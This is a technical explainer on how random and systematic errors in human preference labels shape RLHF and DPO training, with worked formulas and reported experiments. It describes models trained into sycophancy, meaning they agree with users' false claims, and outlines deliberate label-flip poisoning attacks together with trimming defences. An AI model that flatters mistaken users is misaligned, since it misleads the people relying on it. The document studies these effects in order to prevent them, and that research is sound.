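Three of the authors labelled 299 answers to check the grader, which matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. It also matched experts on 93% of a further 99 answers. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other models grade many of the real preference pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, agreement between AI graders on which answer was more validating was only fair to moderate (kappas of 0.29 to 0.41). All three graders' scores gave positive overall margins in all three datasets, so the general result doesn't depend on any one grader. The sharper differences between kinds of claim are less certain because the researchers report them only for the main grader.

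Random grading errors would make the margins too small. If the grader mixed up the more and less agreeable answers in a share $e$ of untied pairs, regardless of which one the rater chose, the measured margin would be the true margin multiplied by $1-2e$. With an error rate of 15%, a true margin of 15 points would appear as 10.5 points.

Systematic errors are harder to rule out. The grader has to judge whether the user's claim is true, and it may make the same mistake as the raters and count agreement with a false claim as warranted. This is most likely for claims that a language model tends to rate as true. Sharma and colleagues defined their hardest misconceptions this way, and raters and the reward model did worst on them. Today's graders make fewer factual errors than Claude 2 did, but their remaining errors would still make the labels look better than they are.

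The grader can also score reassurance as disagreement. Cheng (2025) describes a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong." A model that replies, "No, you did not do anything wrong," contradicts the user but tells them what they want to hear. The grader could rate this reply as a strong challenge on a scale from challenge to validation. This could explain part of the −7.7 margin for unsupported claims about oneself in Community Alignment. If some of those users were putting themselves down, raters who preferred the answer graded as more challenging may have been choosing reassurance.

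The agreeability score can also miss differences in tone, since a flat endorsement and a gushing one can score the same. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to read conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbot's behaviour. People tended to view excitement favourably and fawning unfavourably, while their views of uncritical agreement were mixed. Perceived sycophancy was also consistently associated with perceived empathy. Participants were judging other people's conversations, not giving preference labels, but the results suggest that raters may reward some forms of sycophancy and punish others. The grader also can't assess advice or matters of taste where there is no reference for what is correct, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results leave out some of the conversations in which Cheng and colleagues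 looked for sycophancy.

### Can warranted agreement teach a habit of agreeing?

Even accurate labels might teach a model to agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when users in a dataset are mostly right, the labels may favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. Suppose each of 100 preference pairs contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that contradicts them. If the user is right in 80 pairs, and raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time whether the user is right or wrong, they would choose the agreeing answer in about 74 pairs.

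| | Pairs | Agreeing answer wins | Contradicting answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| User is wrong | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

A reward model that always detected whether the user was right would score agreement 2.20 higher than correction when the user was right and 2.20 lower when the user was wrong. A model that could never detect this would have to use the same score difference in both cases. Since agreement wins 74 of the 100 pairs, that difference would be log(74/26), or about 1.05 in favour of agreement. A model's reward tilt is the amount by which it scores agreement above correction when the user is mistaken. The second model's reward tilt is therefore about 1.05, even though raters chose the correction in nine out of ten pairs where the user was mistaken.

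Real reward models fall somewhere in between. They can recognise many false claims, and are more likely to simply reward agreement with the user when they can't tell that a claim is false. This would fit the finding that the Claude 2 reward model did worst on the hardest misconceptions, but raters also had more trouble with those, so their errors could also explain the result.

In the example, the tilt toward agreement comes from the mix of correct and incorrect user claims. If users were wrong in half of the pairs, agreement would win half the time and the single value would be zero, even with the same raters making the same number of mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking this balance before training and reweighting the data where necessary. However, their training experiments replaced the human labels in these datasets with an AI judge's scores, so the results don't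 show how strongly the warranted agreement in those labels would teach a model to agree with users.

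## What does random label error do, and how do noise-robust methods correct for it?

Random error weakens the preferences in a dataset but does not reverse them. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the answer that corrects a user about Canberra, and every label has a 20% chance of coming out the wrong way round. The correction wins a label if the rater prefers it and records that properly (0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72), or if the rater prefers the other answer and makes a mistake (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). It therefore wins 74% of the labels. For any true share $P$ and flip rate $\varepsilon$, the observed share is

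$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

Random flips multiply the distance from an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.6 here. The preferred answer stays ahead as long as the flip rate is below 50%. At 50% the labels contain no information, and above that they favour the wrong answer.

Bradley–Terry rewards shrink as well, and strong preferences shrink the most. The table shows the effect of a 20% flip rate.

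| True share | True reward difference | Observed share | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Even an answer that every rater prefers would win only 80% of the labels, which would put its reward 1.39 above the other answer's. An answer that everyone rejects, perhaps because it is dangerous, would score only slightly lower than one that 90% of raters reject.

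With unlimited labels, random error would affect the policy much like weaker optimization pressure. If the base policy gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the best policy would give the correction at odds of 2.8 to one instead of nine to one. A smaller $\beta$ could restore the original odds for this pair, but no single $\beta$ would restore them for every pair. Best-of-N selection would not change, because it uses only the order of the scores.

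Flips also make it harder to learn from a limited dataset which answer most annotators prefer. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to distinguish a slight preference from an even split with the same confidence. That is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random label error by flipping a random share of the labels before training. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) did this with a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, trained to write step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, labelled about 60,000 pairs of plans and later judged the results. Before preference training, the small model's plans beat the large model's plans 47.7% of the time.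 DPO raised this to 83.2% with no labels flipped, 83.0% with 10% flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%.

Flipping 30% of the labels reduced a 35-point improvement by 3.6 points, although it shrank the preferences to 40% of their original strength. The number of pairs probably helped limit the loss. The policy also always chose the most probable next word, so a weaker preference for the same plan may not have changed the output. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because each setting had a single training run and each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

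Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, found much larger losses with a different model and task. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on about 27,000 safety preference pairs and measured its attack success rate, the share of test prompts that drew an answer a safety classifier judged unsafe. The rate fell from 73.3% before training to 57.1% after DPO with no added flips. It was 60.8% with 10% flips and 66.3% with 20%. With 30% flips it reached 69.1%, which erased about three-quarters of the improvement. DPO had taught this model less to begin with, and from fewer pairs, so the flips had less signal to weaken.

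The DPO loss helps explain why wrong labels can do disproportionate damage. Each label pushes the policy towards the answer marked as better with a strength of $1-\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the policy's implied reward for that answer minus that for the other. Suppose every rater prefers the correction and 20% of the labels are flipped. Once the policy's implied preference for the correction reaches 90%, each correct label pushes with a strength of 0.1 and each wrong label with 0.9, so the wrong labels supply 69% of the total push. They can start to weaken the policy's preference for the correction, or a large model can memorise them. In a longer DPO run, Liu and colleagues saw a small share of the pairs account for more and more of each update, while accuracy on held-out preferences stalled or fell.

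### Is it best to train only on pairs where raters agree?

If random mistakes caused all disagreement, a developer could avoid most of the mistakes by keeping only the comparisons with the highest agreement. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Gooding and Mansoor tested this idea on summaries of Reddit posts. They took comparisons that more than one person had labelled in the 2020 project *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and drew four training sets of 2,000 each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same spread of agreement as the full data, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

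The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. The researchers also used the reward models to train a small summarizer and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with reference summaries. The mixed set did best on this test too, while the high-agreement reward model did not improve two of the three overlap scores.

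Gooding and Mansoor explain that raters tend to agree when one summary is obviously better. In one pair from the dataset, all 22 votes went to a clear summary over a garbled one, while two competent summaries of another post got 11 votes each. A model trained only on obvious cases may learn superficial signs of quality. Dropping every disputed pair would remove difficult comparisons along with the mistakes.

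The finding that disputed pairs alone make poor training data looks solid, but it is less certain that a mixed set is better than a high-agreement set. The test comparisons were a random sample, so they resembled the mixed set more than the high-agreement set. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The mixed set gave a higher rank correlation than the high-agreement set for relevance (0.74 against 0.51) but a lower one for factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). The random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, yet its correlation for factual consistency was 0.69. Since two such similar sets gave such different results, some of the other differences may also be due to chance.

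### Correcting the loss

Noise-robust methods keep the disputed labels and change how the policy learns from them. Suppose the Canberra pair has many labels, and a 20% flip rate has reduced the share favouring the correction from 90% to 74%. The DPO loss on one label is $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$. Plain DPO's average loss is lowest when $\sigma(h)$ is 74%, so it understates the true 90%. If the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so DPO pushes the policy towards complete certainty.

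Conservative DPO smooths each label by mixing in some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a single label pushes the policy only as far as an 80% preference, or a reward difference of 1.39. This limits the harm from one mistake but does not undo the shrinkage, because smoothing has the same effect as a second round of flips. With many labels, the observed 74% shrinks further, to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74, or about 64%.

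Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, reverses the shrinkage. Solving the flip formula for the true share gives

$$P = \frac{P_{\text{obs}} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For the Canberra pair this is (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60, which is 90%. The same correction works one label at a time if the loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

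Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the one the correct labels would have given, so it is unbiased. But each label now has more influence. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the policy at the correct 90%, a wrong label pushes the policy with a strength of 1.23 instead of 0.9, and a right one with 0.43 instead of 0.1. The errors cancel only if there are enough labels, on this pair or on similar ones. The correction doesn't protect a policy that can memorise single pairs, because the loss on one label falls without limit as $h$ grows.

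Identity preference optimization (IPO) doesn't require knowing the flip rate. It uses a squared loss, $(h-c)^2$, with a fixed target $c$ that rises as $\beta$ falls, so one label can't push $h$ beyond $c$. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the correction, the average loss is lowest at $h = (2p-1)c$. This is $0.48c$ for the observed share of 74% and $0.80c$ for the true share of 90%. Random flips therefore shrink all reward differences by the same factor, 0.6, and a developer can compensate by tuning $\beta$, even if the flip rate is unknown.

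The loss $\sigma(-h)$ also needs no flip rate. On any pair, the losses for a label and its reverse add up to one, so if a share $\varepsilon$ of correct labels is flipped, the average loss becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-h)$, which has its minimum in the same place. Robust preference optimization (ROPO) combines this loss with a small amount of the DPO loss. But $\sigma(-h)$ alone pushes the policy towards certainty for whichever answer has more votes, whether it won 74% of them or 51%. In the plan-writing experiments, without added flips, ROPO's win rate was 82.8%, about the same as DPO's.

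### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the simple choice with an estimated probability $\hat p$ that the first answer is better. Conservative DPO can use it in place of $1-\varepsilon$, so that smoothing varies from pair to pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* instead proposes geometric DPO, which scales the reward difference:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,h\big)$$

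A label of 0.5 makes the factor zero, so the pair has no effect on the policy. With the same label, conservative DPO would pull the policy back to the odds the base policy gave the two answers. The Canberra pair has a soft label of 0.74, which makes the factor 0.48, so at the start of training the push is about half as strong as in plain DPO.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
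| DPO | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Conservative DPO, soft labels | 76.0% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| Geometric DPO, soft labels | 85.5% | 84.3% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

These are win rates against PaLM 2-L in the plan-writing experiment. Geometric DPO did best at every flip rate, and the researchers conclude that it reduces the effect of noise. But its lead over DPO was 2.3 points without added flips and 1.5 points at a 30% flip rate, so it seems to learn better from graded preferences without offering special protection against flips. Conservative DPO did worst, although in a separate test its policy was on average the best at predicting which of two plans the AI rater preferred. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the two tasks. A policy can fit the preference probabilities accurately and still give the highest probability to an inferior answer that was common in the training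 data. It will then choose that answer if it always gives its most probable one.

The probabilities can come from several raters' votes. In these experiments they came from PaLM 2-L, using the probabilities it gave the two verdicts, averaged over both orders of the plans. A third option is to ask raters how strong their preference is and convert each grade into a number. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe one such scheme, which assigns 0.95 to "significantly better" and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to the weaker grades. They object that these values are arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Whether the values are fixed or the boundaries are learned, a grade records how strongly the rater felt. A rater who misses a false claim in a polished answer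 may well call that answer significantly better, and a soft label of 0.95 would then do little to reduce the effect of the mistake.

### Where does the flip rate come from?

Robust DPO requires the flip rate as an input, and so does conservative DPO when each pair has a single label. The rate can be estimated from rater agreement, which gives about 16% for InstructGPT, but this estimate counts differences of taste as mistakes. If 74% of raters prefer the correction and the rest sincerely prefer a gentler answer, raising the 74% to 90% to remove supposed errors shrinks a real minority from 26% to 10%.

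A developer can't tell from the labels alone how many were flipped, because a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped produces the same 74% split as a 74% preference with no flips. Testing on held-out labels doesn't help if they contain the same flips. Even when the true preference is 90%, a model that predicts 74% would fit those labels better, so the test would favour making no correction. The developer needs outside evidence, such as known correct answers or a careful second judgement on a sample of pairs.

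Overestimating the flip rate is risky. Suppose the true rate is 10% and one response wins 82% of the labels, but the developer assumes a rate of 20%. Robust DPO then calculates that response's true share as (0.82 − 0.20)/0.60, or 103%. No policy can match a share above 100%, so the loss pushes the reward difference up without limit. Underestimating the rate only leaves part of the shrinkage in place.

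Flipping labels at a known rate only partly avoids the need to estimate the error rate, because the original labels already contain mistakes. If 16% of them are wrong and a researcher flips a random 20% of all labels, about 30% are wrong afterwards. A method given 20% as its flip rate would correct too little.

### Down-weighting and reversing suspicious labels

Other methods use the policy itself to decide which labels to trust. Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust version of DPO, gives less weight to labels with a high loss:

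$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(h)/\beta'}\big]$$

A smaller $\beta'$ makes the difference in weight bigger. If the labels on the Canberra pair were the whole dataset and $\beta'$ were 2, Dr. DPO would double the reward difference that plain DPO fits, from 1.05 to 2.09. This implies an 89% preference, close to the true 90%, but only because 2 happens to suit a flip rate of 20%. If $\beta'$ were 1 or less, the fitted preference for the majority's answer would go to 100%.

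CompassDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, partly reverses suspicious labels. For each pair, it compares the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one. The difference between the two is simply $-h$, so the most suspicious labels are those that the policy contradicts most strongly. After the first 30% of training, the method replaces part of the loss on a few of these pairs with the loss for the opposite label:

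$$(1-w)\,\ell(h) + w\,\ell(-h)$$

The weight $w$ can reach 1, which fully reverses the label, but its average over each batch of pairs is at most 0.3. CompassDPO also reduces the highest 30% of losses in each batch so that a few pairs cannot dominate an update. In separate tests, reducing these losses improved the results more than reversing labels did.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on Pythia-2.8B. The table shows attack success rates (lower is better) measured with one of their two safety classifiers.

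| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| IPO | 61.7% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| Robust DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO and Dr. DPO did far better than the other methods at every flip rate, but they had almost the same advantage with no flipped labels, so most of the difference between the methods has little to do with the added flips. Dr. DPO with 30% flips still beat plain DPO with none. As flips increased from zero to 30%, the attack success rate rose by 15 points for Dr. DPO, 12 for DPO, 9 for CompassDPO, 8 for robust DPO and 7 for IPO.

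The original safety labels may have contained many mistakes that the better methods overcame, or those methods may simply follow the main pattern in the labels more strongly, which would make any model safer if the labels mostly favored safe answers. Results on three other models, trained without added label flips, are compatible with the second explanation. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 37.9% with conservative DPO, 26.6% with plain DPO and 6.6% with robust DPO. The order was the same on the other two models. The formulas predict this order if conservative DPO's smoothing weakens preferences and robust DPO's unbiased correction strengthens them. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model has learned to judge requests well, because a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero. The researchers say that CompassDPO does not specifically address excessive refusals.

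Reward models can help find suspicious labels before policy training begins. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the pairs in a different order. For about 25% of the pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

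Many of these labels seem to be mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs, it agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs whose labels the reward models most strongly supported, but on only 16% of the 500 whose labels they most strongly contradicted. Reward models trained only on the most contradicted fifth of the training data did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved them. The most strongly supported tenth wasn't the best training set either, perhaps because its pairs were so easy that the models learned surface patterns. Gooding and Mansoor suspected the same of their high-agreement set.

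### Flips that are not random

The flip formula uses one error rate for every pair, but raters make more mistakes on difficult ones. Suppose everyone would prefer the correct answer if they understood the question, but raters err on 5% of easy labels and 45% of hard ones, so the correct answer wins 95% of the easy labels and 55% of the hard ones. With a flip rate of 20%, robust DPO would estimate the true preference for the correct answer at 125% on easy pairs, which is impossible, and 58% on hard ones, far below the actual 100%. Wang and colleagues tried standard noise-correction methods and found them poorly suited to preference data, because they usually assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the example.

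Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider deliberate flips, where an attacker reverses up to $K$ labels to push the policy towards a particular behaviour. The defender doesn't know which labels changed, but knows an upper limit for $K$.

The defence relies on a property of DPO. A label pushes the policy towards one answer with a strength of $1-\sigma(h)$, and the opposite label would push towards the other with a strength of $\sigma(h)$. These add up to one, so reversing a label always changes the push by the same total amount, whatever the policy has learned so far. In the simplified policies that the researchers analyse, the effect of a flip then depends only on $\beta$ and on how much the two answers differ in their features:

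$$s = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l) \rVert$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of numbers that describes an answer to a prompt. Flipping a label does not change the score, so the developer can calculate it before training. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, and Soft-Trim-K reduces their weight instead.

Trimming is most useful when the attacker has targeted high-scoring pairs, but it discards correct labels along with wrong ones. The researchers prove a limit on how far an attack can move the average update after trimming, but this doesn't show that trimming is safer than doing nothing. In plain DPO, $K$ flips can change the average update by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by the number of pairs, and the explicit formula for the limit after trimming contains that quantity plus further terms. The researchers say that their results do not rank the methods.

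Raters who share a bias resemble an attacker in that their mistakes all favour the same kind of answer, but the number of mistakes has no fixed limit. If most raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset, and a developer who hasn't noticed the bias has no basis for choosing $K$.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a user is mistaken and raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The experiments above used only random flips, so we can infer little about this case from their results, but the formulas can be applied to it directly. The table shows the preference each loss produces with many labels on one pair, both in this case and in the earlier one, where raters choose the correction 74% of the time.

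| Loss | Correction wins 74% of labels | Agreement wins 60% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74% for the correction | 60% for agreement |
| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 64% for the correction | 56% for agreement |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 90% for the correction | 67% for agreement |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 89% for the correction | 69% for agreement |
| $\sigma(-h)$, the main part of ROPO | Close to 100% for the correction | Close to 100% for agreement |

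The losses that best restore a correct preference also strengthen a wrong one. Robust DPO estimates the preference for the agreeing answer at (0.60 − 0.20)/0.60, or 67%, which raises the reward tilt from 0.41 to 0.69. If 20% of the labels really are random slips, this estimate is accurate, but the raters' preference is itself wrong. Conservative DPO lowers the tilt to 0.24, but it weakens correct preferences in the same way.

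In principle, the unbiased correction could repair even this case. If the response that corrects the user should get 90% of the labels but gets 40%, the flip rate for such pairs is 62.5%, and the formula then gives (0.40 − 0.625)/(1 − 1.25), which is 90% again. But the developer would need to know which prompts contain a user's mistake and estimate a separate flip rate for them. A single rate would hide the problem, because if one pair in ten has a flip rate of 62.5% and the rest have 16%, the average is about 21%, which looks like ordinary carelessness.

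Filters carry a different risk because they treat labels that conflict with the main pattern as suspect. If raters prefer the response that agrees with a mistaken user in 60 of 100 pairs, and the model learns that pattern, the conflicting labels are the 40 correct ones. Removing half of them would raise the log-odds of agreement from 0.41 to 1.10. Reversing all 40 would leave no label in favour of correcting the user. Using ten reward models doesn't help if they all learned from the same labels, because they will share the raters' bias. A check by GPT-4 can also miss the problem if GPT-4 has the same preference for agreement.

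Filtering can remove correct labels even when the raters are unbiased. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, where users were mostly correct and raters mostly accurate, raters preferred the response that agreed with the user in 74 pairs. A filter based on a model that couldn't tell when a user was mistaken would remove the other 26 labels, 18 of them correct and eight mistaken. It would keep the two labels that wrongly rewarded agreement with a mistaken user.

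A filter could reduce the bias if the model could identify the false claims. Most labels in a dataset may reward accuracy. If the model has learned that pattern and can correctly identify Australia's capital, the filter would remove the labels that favour Sydney. It would be least reliable on claims that the model cannot check, which are often the claims that raters also find hardest.

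## When does a consistent rater bias become a trait of the model?

If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with a mistaken user, a model trained on their labels may agree with mistaken users slightly more often than before, or almost always. The result depends on how often the base policy already agreed, how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and how much the rewards vary between answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. It first shows how the reward affects the policy's behaviour, then traces the reward back to the raters' choices.

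They measure sycophancy as the probability that the policy endorses the user's belief, averaged over prompts in which that belief is false. The user may only imply the belief, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Factual mistakes the model would make without a cue from the user don't count.

### How a reward tilt changes behaviour

Let $k = 1/\beta$ stand for the optimization pressure, so that the best policy in RLHF multiplies the base probability of each answer by the weight $e^{kr}$ before rescaling. (Shapira and colleagues use the symbol β for this inverse.) They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with this weight under the base policy, meaning that the answers that show it have above-average weights. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change in its probability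 is

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $p$ is the base policy's probability of the behaviour, $m_1$ is the average weight of the answers that show it, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the others.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time. Suppose also that raters favour agreement 60 to 40, and that every agreeing answer has the same reward advantage of 0.41 over every correction. At $k = 1$, an agreeing answer has 1.5 times the weight of a correction, so agreement rises by (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5) / 1.15, or about 9 points, to 39%. At $k = 5$, an agreeing answer has 7.6 times the weight, and agreement rises to 76%.

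By contrast, if raters truly prefer the correction 70 to 30 and random error flips 20% of their labels, the correction still wins 62% of the labels. The table shows how often the policy would agree with the false claim after training, from a starting rate of 30%.

| Preference in the labels | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 for agreement | 39% | 49% | 76% | 96% |
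| 70 to 30 for correction | 16% | 7% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 70 to 30 for correction, with 20% random flips | 21% | 14% | 4% | 0.3% |

Training harder compensates for randomly flipped labels but makes the consistent bias worse. A developer who responds to noisy labels this way will therefore improve the model on some prompts and make it more sycophantic on others.

When the pressure is weak, the weight $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the change in behaviour is approximately $k\,p(1-p)$ times the reward tilt, the difference between the average reward of agreeing answers and that of corrections. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of 8.5 points at $k = 1$, close to the exact 9.1. At $k = 10$, it gives a rise of 85 points from a base of 30%, which is impossible. Comparing average rewards is therefore a reliable guide to the change in behaviour only when the pressure is weak.

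Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but uses an answer's rank instead of its reward. If $U$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, a behaviour changes by $N$ times its covariance with $U^{N-1}$. When every agreeing answer outranks every correction, choosing the best of four drafts raises agreement from 30% to 76%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a rater preference of 51 to 49 would have the same effect if nothing else about the answers affected their rewards. With that preference, RLHF at $k = 5$ would raise agreement only to 34%. In practice, answers also differ in quality, so a small advantage would often not determine which draft is selected.

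### From raters' choices to a reward tilt

To find where the tilt comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't show which kind raters prefer. For each mixed pair, the researchers convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer into log-odds, and then average over the answers that the base policy gives:

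$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the number of labels is unlimited, $B$ equals the reward tilt. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer at a constant rate of 60%, $B$ is 0.41.

This bias depends on the user's position, not the topic. Raters might prefer agreement with users who argue on false grounds, whether those users praise a tax or condemn it. $B$ would then be positive for both kinds of prompt. A dataset with equal numbers of users on each side would look politically balanced but still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

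The same number of wrong labels can have very different effects depending on their direction. Suppose again that raters truly prefer the correction 70 to 30. The next table compares random flips with one-sided errors, which always turn a vote for the correction into a vote for agreement. The last two columns apply the formula for the best policy at $k = 5$, assuming the base policy agrees 30% of the time.

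| Wrong labels | Correction's share, random flips | Correction's share, one-sided errors | Policy agrees, random flips | Policy agrees, one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 62% | 50% | 4% | 30% |
| 30% | 58% | 40% | 8% | 76% |
| 40% | 54% | 30% | 16% | 97% |

One-sided errors cancel the raters' true preference when 20% of the labels are wrong and reverse it when more are. Random flips reverse it only when more than 50% of the labels are wrong.

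### Simulated errors

Few experiments have compared random and systematic contamination directly, and the available simulations leave out policy training. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict simulated raters' scores from the scores of ten AI judges. A language model played the raters as 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The researchers then replaced a growing share of these raters with distorted versions. Some added random variation of about three points on a ten-point scale, some scored consistently up to two points too high or too low, and some compressed the 0–10 scale into 2–8.

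With no distorted raters, the small models explained about 57% of the variation in the scores. Random variation left this figure above 50% when 30% of the raters were distorted. Consistent shifts and scale compression brought it below 40% when half of them were. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that their method copes with some noise but has trouble with systematic distortion. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they refer to different shares of distorted raters. The measure also counts errors that would not matter in preference data. A rater who adds two points to every answer, or compresses the scale, still ranks any two answers in the same order.

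Afsharrad and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern when they trained reward models on graded preferences. A systematic shift in the grades barely changed the models' benchmark results. Random labels did more damage, gradually lowering accuracy on RewardBench from 80% when a quarter of the labels were random to 76% at half and 72% at three-quarters. When all the labels were random, accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing.

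The two simulations conflict less than they appear to, because one measures exact scores and the other measures which answer ranks higher. Neither simulates raters who favour a particular kind of answer, but together they show that an error can be consistent without harming a reward model. A rater who grades everything too generously may do no harm, but one who is generous only to answers that agree with the user biases the reward model toward agreement.

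### When the bias does not grow

If the base policy is already sure of its answer, even a real preference for agreement makes it only slightly more sycophantic at low optimization pressure. In that case the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, which Shapira and colleagues say effectively eliminates the amplification. But a confident base policy delays the increase more than it prevents it. If the base policy agrees with the false claim 1% of the time and the reward advantage is 0.41, agreement rises only to 1.5% at $k = 1$, but to 7% at $k = 5$ and 37% at $k = 10$.

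A few strong preferences for correction can also outweigh many weak preferences for agreement, because $B$ averages log-odds rather than votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and 60% of raters prefer them to a correction. The other tenth endorse something dangerous, and 99% of raters prefer the correction. Agreement then wins 54% of the mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds for agreement are −0.09, which tilts the reward slightly towards correction.

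This exception is fragile. As pressure rises, the policy can stop giving the dangerous answers and give the mild ones more often. In this example, agreement starts to increase once $k$ passes about 0.1, which is very weak pressure. At $k = 5$ it would reach 75%, almost as high as it would be without the dangerous answers. A reward that favours correction on average therefore doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic policy.

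Extreme rewards can also reverse whether agreement rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, most corrections score 0, and a few corrections score very high. If 5% of corrections score 3, agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and agreement rises from 30% to 37% at $k = 1$. At $k = 2$, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement falls to 13%.

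The reverse case is more worrying. If all corrections score 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for 5% that score 3, agreement falls to 24% at $k = 1$ and then rises to 55% at $k = 2$. This could happen if raters normally prefer to see a mistake corrected but prefer an unusually persuasive defence of it even more. Sharma and colleagues' test with highly polished false answers suggests that such defences exist, at least for misconceptions that are hard to check. A developer who saw sycophancy fall after light training could then be surprised to see it rise with stronger training.

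The last exception is misspecification, where no set of Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing answers and two corrections. Raters prefer the correction in three of the four mixed comparisons, but one agreeing answer beats one correction 98% of the time. That single result makes the average log-odds positive, at 0.32, which favours agreement. The preferences are also circular, so the reward model cannot fit them all, and its fitted rewards slightly favour correction, with a tilt of −0.07.

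They also prove a limit on how much harm such a compromise can do. If all the relevant probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$\text{reward tilt} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

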